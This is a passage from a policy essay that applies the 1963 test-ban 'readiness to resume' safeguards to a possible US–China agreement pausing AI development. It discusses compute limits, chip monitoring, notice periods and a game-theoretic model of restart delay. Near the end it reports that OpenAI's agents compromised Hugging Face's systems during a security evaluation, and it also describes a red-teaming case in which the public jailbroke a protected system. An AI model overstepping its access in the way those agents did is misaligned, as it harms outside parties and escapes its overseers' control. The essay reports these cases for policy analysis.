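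Another objection is that organisations kept ready to resume will press for a chance to do so. Their budgets depend on the possibility of resumption, so they have reason to describe the other side as untrustworthy and the agreement as fragile. Medalia matches his proposed safeguards with the communities responsible for them. The weapons laboratories, for instance, would work on warhead research and, together with the Nevada Test Site, maintain the ability to resume testing. This division of labour is good administration, but it also gives some group a financial interest in each safeguard.

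The American record supports this objection for Safeguard A, which the Joint Chiefs cited during Carter's negotiations to argue for more tests. It supports the objection much less for Safeguard C, whose backers could not even protect its budget. Neglect seems to have been the greater danger for a capacity meant to remain unused.

### Did Safeguard C deter the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing after the treaty, and the United States never had to use Safeguard C. Soviet leaders may have considered a surprise series of tests and decided that the American response would come too quickly, or they may equally have had no wish to leave the treaty. The Joint Chiefs' statement records their fears in 1963 but is not evidence of Soviet intentions. Showing that readiness deterred a breakout would require Soviet records in which officials weighed the American preparations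 before deciding against one.

The absence of a breakout is, by itself, weak evidence that readiness helped the treaty hold. Suppose again that the chance of defection was 20 percent without readiness, and that readiness halved it if it worked. The treaty would have had a 90 percent chance of surviving if readiness worked and an 80 percent chance if it made no difference.

The Soviet Union had several other reasons to stay in the treaty. It had conducted an enormous series of atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, and it could continue to develop warheads underground. Resuming atmospheric tests would have freed the United States to do the same. The United States had shown in 1962 that it could rebuild its overseas test organisation within months, even after neglecting it. Safeguard C could add to these reasons only by making that slow response faster.

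The programme's decline provides a better test. If Soviet restraint had depended on fear of a prompt American response, it should have become less secure as that response grew slower. The United States accepted longer delays in 1969 and had lost most of the programme by 1976. Yet the Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing in the 15 years before its collapse. It may not have known how far the programme had declined, because Kennedy's promise was public and the Joint Chiefs' later assessments were secret. By then it also had long experience of underground testing, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences had removed one of the best reasons for high-altitude tests.

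Readiness was therefore probably not needed to deter the Soviet Union after the mid-1970s. Its effect from 1965 to 1969 is harder to judge. The United States could then drop test bombs within two months, and both sides still had urgent questions about missile defence. Readiness may have mattered in those years, but the Soviet Union still showed restraint after the programme decayed, so readiness was probably never the main reason the treaty held.

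## What readiness to resume would consist of in an AI agreement

The United States and China have begun official talks about the risks of AI, but neither has agreed to stop developing anything. Their negotiators held a first dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel through which the two governments would report incidents to each other. Beijing confirmed both the next day, but called the talks an "AI Dialogue" instead of using "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which otherwise differ little.

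The next exchange was due by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.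 Press reports up to early December mention no separate session of the dialogue, though the presidents expected to meet again that month in Miami.

Each government has given the other reasons for doubt. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he also said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder which remark described American policy. American officials have their own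 worries. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries.

An agreement to limit AI development would therefore start with very little trust, as the test ban did, and a government asked to sign one might want safeguards like those of 1963. It would care about the AI equivalent of readiness time for tests, the restart delay, which is the time between a decision to resume paused development and the return to full speed.

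### Permitted research

Safeguard A kept weapon designers at work on explosions that the treaty allowed. Its counterpart in an AI agreement would be whatever research and training the limits left legal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out in detail what that might include. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The agreement they drafted would be led by the United States and China and would last until the danger had passed, which could take decades.

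Its main limits apply to the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| below 10²² FLOP | free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | approved techniques only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | banned |

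Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lowest limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. The limit on further training exists because 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them openly, in copies that no government could recall.

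Companies could keep running their existing models. They could also build systems for particular uses, such as driving or medical diagnosis, and the agreement's technical body could exempt some of these from the training limits.

All this would keep many engineers employed, but it matches Safeguard A only loosely. American designers learned a great deal from underground tests while putting little fallout into the air, so their work did not defeat the treaty's most immediate purpose. Permitted AI research, however, could produce the very capability that an AI agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single invention can also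 bring a sudden jump, as the transformer did. This design, which is behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, since a limit on computation alone would let capabilities grow through better algorithms. The restrictions would make it harder for a government to stay ready to resume, because they cover the work that would best keep a laboratory in practice.

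An agreement could permit safety research, but this overlaps with capability research. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The method also helped turn language models into popular products. A government could keep its capability researchers working by calling their work safety research, and its rival might suspect it of doing this even if it was not.

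### Staff and computing clusters

Safeguard B promised laboratories that could attract and keep scientists. AI companies have an advantage here because customers already pay to use their models, while the weapon laboratories and the Pacific test programme had no comparable source of money. Under the MIRI draft, large data centres could stay where they are and in private ownership, and their operators would maintain the chips, power supplies and networks without a readiness budget.

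The draft does limit how much computing capacity a party could hold in reserve. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors could visit. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a party that could not replace them would soon lose its ability to resume. The draft permits replacement and modest expansion, but it lets the governing council cap annual production so that no party can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

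People are harder to keep. An agreement would stop the work of designing new models and managing their training, and running finished models for customers exercises different skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. A government following Safeguard B would pay them to stay together. The MIRI draft instead treats them as a risk, and would let American and Chinese officials interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

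An agreement could combine the two approaches by paying researchers to work on safety in groups that inspectors visit. But a company that kept its best model designers together on full pay while forbidding them to design models would visibly be preparing to resume.

### Stored models and restart plans

Much of the AI counterpart to Safeguard C would consist of files. A laboratory could store finished models, the saved state of an interrupted training run, the training data and the code. It could also keep a plan naming the people to recall and the clusters they would use, much as the Logistics Planning Group kept the Gray Book for the Pacific tests. Files cost little to store and do not wear out, though engineers might have to adapt old code to newer chips.

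This kind of readiness is cheap to maintain and easy to hide. Soviet intelligence could in principle have counted the aircraft at Kirtland, but a saved model fits on a small stack of drives. A rival could not tell from outside how much a laboratory had stored, or whether it had deleted what it promised to delete.

A stored model is no longer comparable to test equipment once the model itself is dangerous. Unlike the dummy bombs of the Pacific exercises, it is a finished product that a thief or an impatient government could use at once. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe, partly because governments would afterwards have to control the running of models as well as their training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Under a later agreement, each side might be storing systems that could speed up AI research. The parties could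 lock such models away under joint seal, but a party that needed its rival's permission to open the store would not be ready to resume in the sense the Joint Chiefs intended.

Rehearsal would also be awkward, because an AI equivalent of the Pacific exercises would involve restarting training on a full-size cluster. By the MIRI figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so 100,000 of them at the same efficiency would reach it in less than three hours. Engineers could practise with dummy calculations that trained nothing, but they would first have to convince the inspectors that no training was taking place.

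### Monitoring chips and data centres

Unlike a nuclear test, a training run produces no debris or seismic signal. An AI version of Safeguard D would require governments to locate the chips and then determine what they were running.

Larger data centres are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that those with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent, are hard to hide because of their buildings and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential to making them. However, China is building its own supply chain, and some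 chips already sold may be unaccounted for. Mint reported in November 2026 that the US government was investigating possible chip smuggling.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The draft lists cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and heat, and repeat runs of an operator's declared work. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing ordinary use. Military and intelligence data centres could have lighter physical inspection and more automatic monitoring, but Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might find this unfair.

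In 1963 Kennedy could promise better monitoring in a letter to two senators because his government could carry out most of it alone. With AI, an American president could promise to spend more on intelligence about Chinese data centres, but could not send inspectors into them without China's consent. The most useful part of an AI version of Safeguard D would therefore have to be in the agreement itself.

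### A fast restart or a slow breakout

Safeguard C was meant to let the United States resume testing quickly. An AI agreement could instead aim to slow every party's restart by limiting the chips, factories or research needed for a breakout. The two aims conflict because a compliant party would need the same resources to resume as a cheat would need to break out.

The choice depends a great deal on what the parties fear. If a government mainly fears that its rival will gain a lead, the ability to resume limits its loss, as readiness did under the test ban. If it fears superintelligence no matter who builds it, a second project does not undo the harm of the first and may add to the danger.

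Scher and colleagues hold the second view. They write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so they would respond to one by stopping the offender. Countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft agreement would concentrate chips in declared facilities, partly because governments could disable them there. Under this draft, the parties would stay ready to enforce the limits.

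They suggest that if the parties destroyed their AI chips and dismantled the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They rejected this option, although it would make a breakout slowest, because people would lose the benefits of existing AI and because they think inspectors can verify how owners use the chips. They acknowledge the objection that keeping the chips could leave other countries too little time to stop a breakout. To slow one down, they would require the United States and China to agree before anyone transferred chip-making equipment, even to another party to the agreement. Otherwise a country might join, build up its factories and withdraw.

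Scher and colleagues list several other objections to their own draft, including that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could misuse their power to monitor researchers. They reply that the present race is more dangerous for both liberty and survival, since between one and ten people might control a superintelligence that a company had built. Some critics favour a short pause in which AI systems would do the research needed to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might be incapable of this or untrustworthy, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create.

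Much of the case rests on their claim that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least that chance of an extremely bad outcome. A government that accepted the figure might well agree to decades of restraint, but one that thought the risk far smaller would see the draft as giving up a large advantage for little benefit, and would probably want its own laboratories ready to resume.

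Even leaders who accepted the MIRI argument might later suspect a secret project. Scher and colleagues foresee that such leaders may have to weigh the project's chances of success against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They would not have that choice without some capacity to restart. This could be an argument for keeping the capacity or for getting rid of it.

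### Destroying new capacity if the deal fails

Another proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls for destroying the computing capacity built after the deal if the deal falls apart.

Such a rule would address a problem that the test ban did not have. If the parties kept building data centres during a long agreement, a collapse after ten years would start a much faster race than the one they had stopped. Destroying the new capacity would return them to roughly the amount of hardware they had at the start. Until then, they could use the growing capacity for permitted purposes. The prospect of losing its investment would discourage a party from leaving, though it would still have the right to leave.

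The obvious criticism is that the parties would have to carry out the destruction when they trusted each other least. Each would want to see the other's chips destroyed first, and a party planning a breakout would have reason to delay. If one side used missiles or saboteurs to destroy the other's chips, the collapse of the agreement could lead to war. Inspectors could supervise the destruction only if both sides let them stay after the deal had failed. Advance preparation might help. For example, the parties could place new data centres in a third country or fit them with a disabling mechanism that neither side could block.

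The rule also could not undo what researchers had learned about algorithms, so the old hardware could produce better models than it could when the deal began. Returning to the original amount of hardware would favour whichever country had more of it at the signing. If that was the United States, China would have a strong reason to object, or to build as much as it could before the negotiations ended.

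### Limits built into the hardware

If the chips enforced the limits, the parties could rely less on good faith in a crisis. The MIRI draft allows for chips with a remote switch that the governing council could use if it were unable to verify a party's compliance. It would also let the technical body restrict the speed of chips or of the connections between them.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes a stronger form, in which the signatories collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any of them could halt the others' AI development by withholding its key. This would be close to the opposite of Safeguard C, since a party could not resume on its existing chips until it had removed the locks or persuaded the others to open them. The arrangement is attractive because a party that wanted to cheat would face the same delay.

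The technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues rely on 2024 estimates by Aarne, Fist and Withers that mechanisms secure against capable states that would face serious consequences if caught would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions might be available within months. Scher and colleagues saw little progress in the following year, though they hope engineers could fit locks to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them. Until then, they expect chip owners to find ways around remote monitoring, so they would rely on on-site inspectors or switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

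If the lock worked, a government might instead fear that its rival would use it to shut down data centres during a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. Hospitals, banks and armies may come to depend on those same data centres. The government could try to reduce this risk by requiring several parties to act together, but a party under suspicion might then be able to block the shutdown of its own chips. In the MIRI draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus for any active decision. If switching off a party's chips counted as such a decision, that party could veto it.

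Finke hopes that governments will build enforceable infrastructure, but he assumes in his recommendations that they have not. In his scenario, the signatories comply mainly because violating the agreement would damage their reputations.

### How the limits would end

Finke mainly discusses how an agreement would end, and he says this has received little attention because earlier proposals concentrated on the restrictions. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a limit on training computation like the one in the MIRI draft, and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In his scenario, some country outside the agreement would still have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

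Finke studied eight agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment, and found that none stated when its purpose would be complete. The agreements mostly dealt with parties that wanted to leave before that point. The test ban has the same gap. For an AI agreement, he looked for "relaxation conditions", under which the limit on computation would rise step by step as AI became safer. He judged the candidates on how accurately they reflected the real risk, how easily the parties could verify them, how much sovereignty they left to each state and whether earlier treaties had used them successfully. He gave the most weight to accuracy, followed by sovereignty.

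| Condition for relaxing the limits or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A single global AI project | medium | high | low | low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |

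He considers progress in safety the most accurate measure, but shows that tests of it can be misleading. In one experiment, paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty organisation that had looked only at the first result might have raised the limit too soon. The parties could also use the number of AI incidents as a guide, but someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents deliberately.

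Since nobody yet knows the right conditions, Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works them out. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

The plan gives governments something definite to sign, but it would also encourage them to stay ready to resume. A party that wanted to resume could apparently reject both the conditions and the extension, so every party would have to prepare in case the limits ended in the fifth year. Finke recognises that developers who expected a fixed term to end could spend its last months preparing, and that the restrictions might have to cover those preparations too. Scher and colleagues object to the length because they think a five-year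 pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short to make superintelligence safe.

Finke would also let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty does. He proposes four months' notice, based on a case in which a country outside the agreement has fallen well behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the signatories could be free to resume by the time the new one was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. He notes that construction could become faster, and that his reasoning would change if the signatories could reliably predict or prevent such a build-up.

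He would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. He points to the disputes over North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But the naval treaty is weak support for omitting the clause, because any party could end the treaty when its minimum term of about 14 years was up, provided it had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

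The four-month period leaves the signatories no time to hesitate. If they discovered the new data centre a month after construction began, or spent a month arguing about it, they would still be bound by the limit when it opened. A short notice period also gives the other parties less time to respond when one leaves for a bad reason. Finke's calculation covers only the legal delay. A signatory could use the four months to recall its researchers and prepare its clusters, but if restarting took longer than that, it would not yet be training at full speed when the notice expired.

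## How quickly paused AI development could restart, and whether that is quick enough

A restart is quick enough if a country can resume work before a cheating rival gains a lead that matters. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a way to calculate this response window. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. In the model, the window shrinks throughout the pause, even if neither country cheats.

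### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge developed at the frontier. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it helps a great deal while the gap is wide and very little once the gap is narrow. A follower six months behind therefore needs more than six months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. If its own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs is

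catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, diffusion has to supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *Plan A*.

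In the full model, research also speeds up as computing power grows. The two countries keep buying chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, their research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that begins to cheat after one year has the same models it had at the start of the pause, but twice the capacity to improve them. It would catch up in 8.61 months instead of 12, or in 5.74 months if it began after two years.

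To stay ahead, the leader has to detect the secret programme and restart its own development before the follower catches up. The time needed to catch up can shrink during a pause, so an inspection standard that was adequate at first may become too slow. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 of the pause and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met a one-year standard, but the follower caught up more than a month before they found out.

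### The price of deterrence

The leader would prefer that the follower never tried. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and assigns a further 4 to controlling the most advanced AI. The two countries would share that 4 equally in an open race or under the agreement. Full development reduces a country's value by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and is more likely when more countries are advancing.

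| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, so they end up in a race that both like less than a pause. Monitoring changes this if the other country restarts when it discovers cheating in time, because the cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying gets a country 2.5, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better on average.

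How much monitoring that takes depends on the window. With 12 months to respond, it would be enough to have inspections that need about 31 months on average to find a secret programme. With a shorter window, inspectors have to work faster, and both countries have to pay more. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between a pause and a race. At the price Gan assumes, that buys inspections with an average detection time of 18 months. The shortest window in which such inspections still deter cheating is

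ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] × 18 months ≈ 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, which is less than a third of the way through a five-year pause like the one in *Plan A*. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but the burden of inspections would outweigh what the countries gain from the agreement.

A government might want much more than deterrence on these terms. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of not being discovered in time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find a secret programme in about five months on average. The burden on each country, calculated from the same values, would be about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even a 10 percent chance of escape would fall far short of the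 MIRI draft's aim of preventing every breakout.

### Adding the restart delay

The analysis so far assumes that the leader restarts at once. In practice it would have to recall staff, clear chips of other work and check its systems, while the follower continued to advance. Gan subtracts the time needed to restart from the response window. A one-month delay moves the last date on which cooperation can hold from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

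The follower's catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause, so each extra month of restart delay shortens the time the agreement could last by about four months.

The last two columns below are arithmetic from the paper's values.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Average detection time needed, with no restart delay (months) | Longest restart delay that permits cooperation (months) |
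|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31.3 | 5.11 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 | 3.36 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 | 1.72 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 18.5 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 | none |

A restart delay of 1.72 months would therefore end cooperation at month 12, and a delay of more than 5.11 months would prevent cooperation from the start. A country that needed seven or eight months to restart, as the United States did in 1962, could not make this agreement work, even if it had perfect information on the day it decided to respond.

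Legal delay counts too. Finke's proposed four-month notice period, if it also applied after a violation, would bring the last date forward to about month 4, before anyone had restarted a training run. An agreement would therefore need a right to resume immediately if the other side broke it, like the one Dirksen obtained from Kennedy in 1963.

Cheaper inspections help cooperation last despite a slow restart. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8 with an immediate restart and until month 25.4 with a two-month delay. At twice the original cost, cooperation fails even with an immediate restart. A government with a limited budget would have to weigh the cost of a faster restart against that of better inspections. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs asked for both, as Safeguards C and D, and nobody seems to have calculated how far one could replace the other.

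The leader might not need to return to full speed immediately. In Gan's example, the leader usually puts half of its computing power into making models more capable, but if it restarts before the follower catches up, it can stay ahead using less than 1 percent. This is because the follower depends heavily on diffusion from the leader, which stops once it catches up. A small group that could restart quickly might therefore be more useful than a large one that took months to assemble. But a leader moving this slowly would soon have almost no lead, and so no time to respond to anything else.

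### A shorter pause, or fewer chips

The countries could also end the pause earlier. A secret programme started near the end of an agreed pause has too little time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. When deterrence fails at month 18.9, the follower would need another 6.89 months to draw level. If the pause were due to end by about month 26, a programme started after deterrence fails could not catch up in time. Everybody would know the end date and could prepare for it, so the restart delay would matter less. However, both countries might start racing again once the pause ended.

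Limits on chips would slow the growth in computing power that causes the problem. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9, even with an immediate restart. Slower growth should make it last longer, which is a good reason to include the MIRI draft's cap on chip production even in an agreement that mainly limits training. The two countries could also commit to equal safety research and check that both do it, which would make a pause safer and therefore more valuable to each of them. Gan estimates that this could extend cooperation to month 25.5, provided that checking the research adds little to the cost of monitoring.

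### Would the leader carry out the threat?

Once inspectors have found a secret programme, the compliant country has to choose between joining a race, worth 1.0 in the example, and continuing to wait, worth 0.6. It restarts because a race gives it an equal share of control. The general condition is

(1 − p₂) × χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

The left side is the share of control that the country recovers (χZ, here 2) multiplied by the chance of surviving a race. The right side is the extra cost of development (c − d, here 0.6) plus the additional risk to everything else the country values (Y, here 1). The chance of catastrophe is p₁ if one country advances and p₂ if both do. If these are 20 and 40 percent, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the threat is credible.

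If the chance that a race ends in catastrophe rises to 53 percent and the other values stay the same, racing and letting the rival go ahead become equally bad for a government. Above 53 percent, a rational government would let its rival go ahead. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Below that point, a more dangerous race makes the agreement easier to sustain, because both countries gain more by avoiding it. At 50 percent, for instance, the necessary window falls from 6.89 months to about 4.9. A few percentage points higher, the threat to restart is no longer credible, so the agreement can no longer be enforced.

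The AI Futures Project's original scenario lies beyond this point. When Gan uses its risk estimates, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would prefer to wait. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, however, the follower's catch-up time is too short, so cooperation can be enforced for only about four months. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from avoiding a race that they would stop paying for adequate monitoring almost immediately.

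The danger may also discourage cheating. Under the formulas behind the table of outcomes, a lone breakout would stop being tempting if its chance of catastrophe exceeded 34 percent. But this deters a country only if it believes the risk is that high. The most worrying case is one in which a cautious government thinks a race would probably be fatal and its rival thinks the danger is small. The rival would then be tempted to cheat, and the cautious government would be reluctant to restart.

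This difficulty was less severe for Safeguard C, because resuming American atmospheric tests would have spread fallout and damaged the country's reputation but would not have carried a large risk of destroying the United States. For AI, a government that could not credibly threaten to resume development would need another response, such as sanctions or disabling the rival's data centres. In Gan's model, the government can only restart or wait, so the fact that the threat fails there does not mean that every agreement on very dangerous AI must fail.

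### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much a government values control of advanced AI compared with survival, or how much of a burden inspections would be on the same scale. The speed of development, the follower's lag and its catch-up time come from one scenario, not from measurements of the United States and China. The general mechanism is more dependable. A secret project with more computing power catches up sooner, and a slower response leaves less time to stop it.

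Catching up may also matter less than the calculation implies. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models after a year, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead, such as carry out a successful cyberattack on its rival. If building that AI first is what matters, the leader could accept a much longer restart delay.

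Other plausible changes make the problem worse. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short for cooperation to begin at the original cost of monitoring, but long enough if inspections cost half as much. If the leader expected to win 60 percent of the control in an open race, the follower would have less to gain from the agreement and cooperation would end before month 3.

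The original calculation also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time shrinks too, because the leader's computing power also grows, the last date can fall to month 12.4. The calculation includes a restart delay only for the leader. A real follower would also take time to restart, and that delay would tempt the leader in the same way.

Gan assumes that inspectors' findings are always true and public, and that a restart puts the two countries back on equal terms. The American record gives reasons to doubt the first assumption. Experts could not agree about the flash of 1979, and in 1987 American officials would not publish their evidence of Soviet fallout. Arguing over doubtful evidence would use up some of the time available for the restart. False alarms could be worse, because a country that restarted by mistake would begin the race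 it had been trying to prevent. Gan's costs of monitoring also leave out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

### Setting limits by breakout time

An agreement can also allow time for a response by slowing a potential violator. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. This interval, called breakout time, was meant to give other governments a year to notice and respond.

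A proposal from September 2026 would apply this method to AI. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, such as models that could carry out AI research without human help or enable a biological weapons attack. They would then restrict models and chips until the estimated time was at least two to three years. The estimate might be badly wrong, so the extra time is meant to make a real margin of one year likely.

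The authority in charge would tighten the limits when circumstances changed. If someone leaked a more efficient way to train models, it could lower the permitted level of capability and order companies to destroy their most advanced models. It could also allow stronger models if each owner had fewer chips. Adjusting the limits would address the main weakness of a fixed pause in Gan's model, where a secret programme becomes quicker every month while the rules stay the same.

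Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium, where inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh the material they produce. Better AI models help researchers build their successors, so the last stage may take less time than the one before it, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half easier to enrich. Thousands of companies and laboratories also already have AI chips, while Iran had no bombs when it accepted limits on enrichment. Production of new chips is easier to control, because ASML sells only about 60 of its most advanced chip-making machines a year.

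The proposal's target of a two-to-three-year breakout time is ambitious even by its own figures. It estimates that AI that can improve itself without human help is one to two years away at the present pace, so a freeze at today's level would not provide enough time. Destroying the leading private models would still leave the best public ones, which cannot be recalled and are about six to eight months behind. That would bring the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. Restrictions on chips and research would probably have to provide the remaining time.

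Destroying models would also reduce the lead that allows the front-runner to restart before a cheating follower catches up. If the breakout time were three years, the front-runner might not need to restart, because governments would have time to stop the cheat by other means. But if those means failed, the compliant countries would start from the same reduced level as the cheat had, and might take just as long to produce a dangerous model.

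The Iran agreement also shows that a long breakout time cannot protect a deal from domestic politics. The United States left the agreement in 2018, after a change of president.

### The company pauses of 2026

Nobody has restarted AI development after a long pause required by an agreement. Two American companies stopped and restarted some of their training in 2026, but for their own reasons.

In July, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited ability to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each project separately to decide whether work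 could continue. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release.

The pause was narrow. OpenAI pointed out in *Pacing our model development* that it had not stopped all research, training or customer products. It also voluntarily told the government that it would delay the release of its Astra model, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that promise in February.

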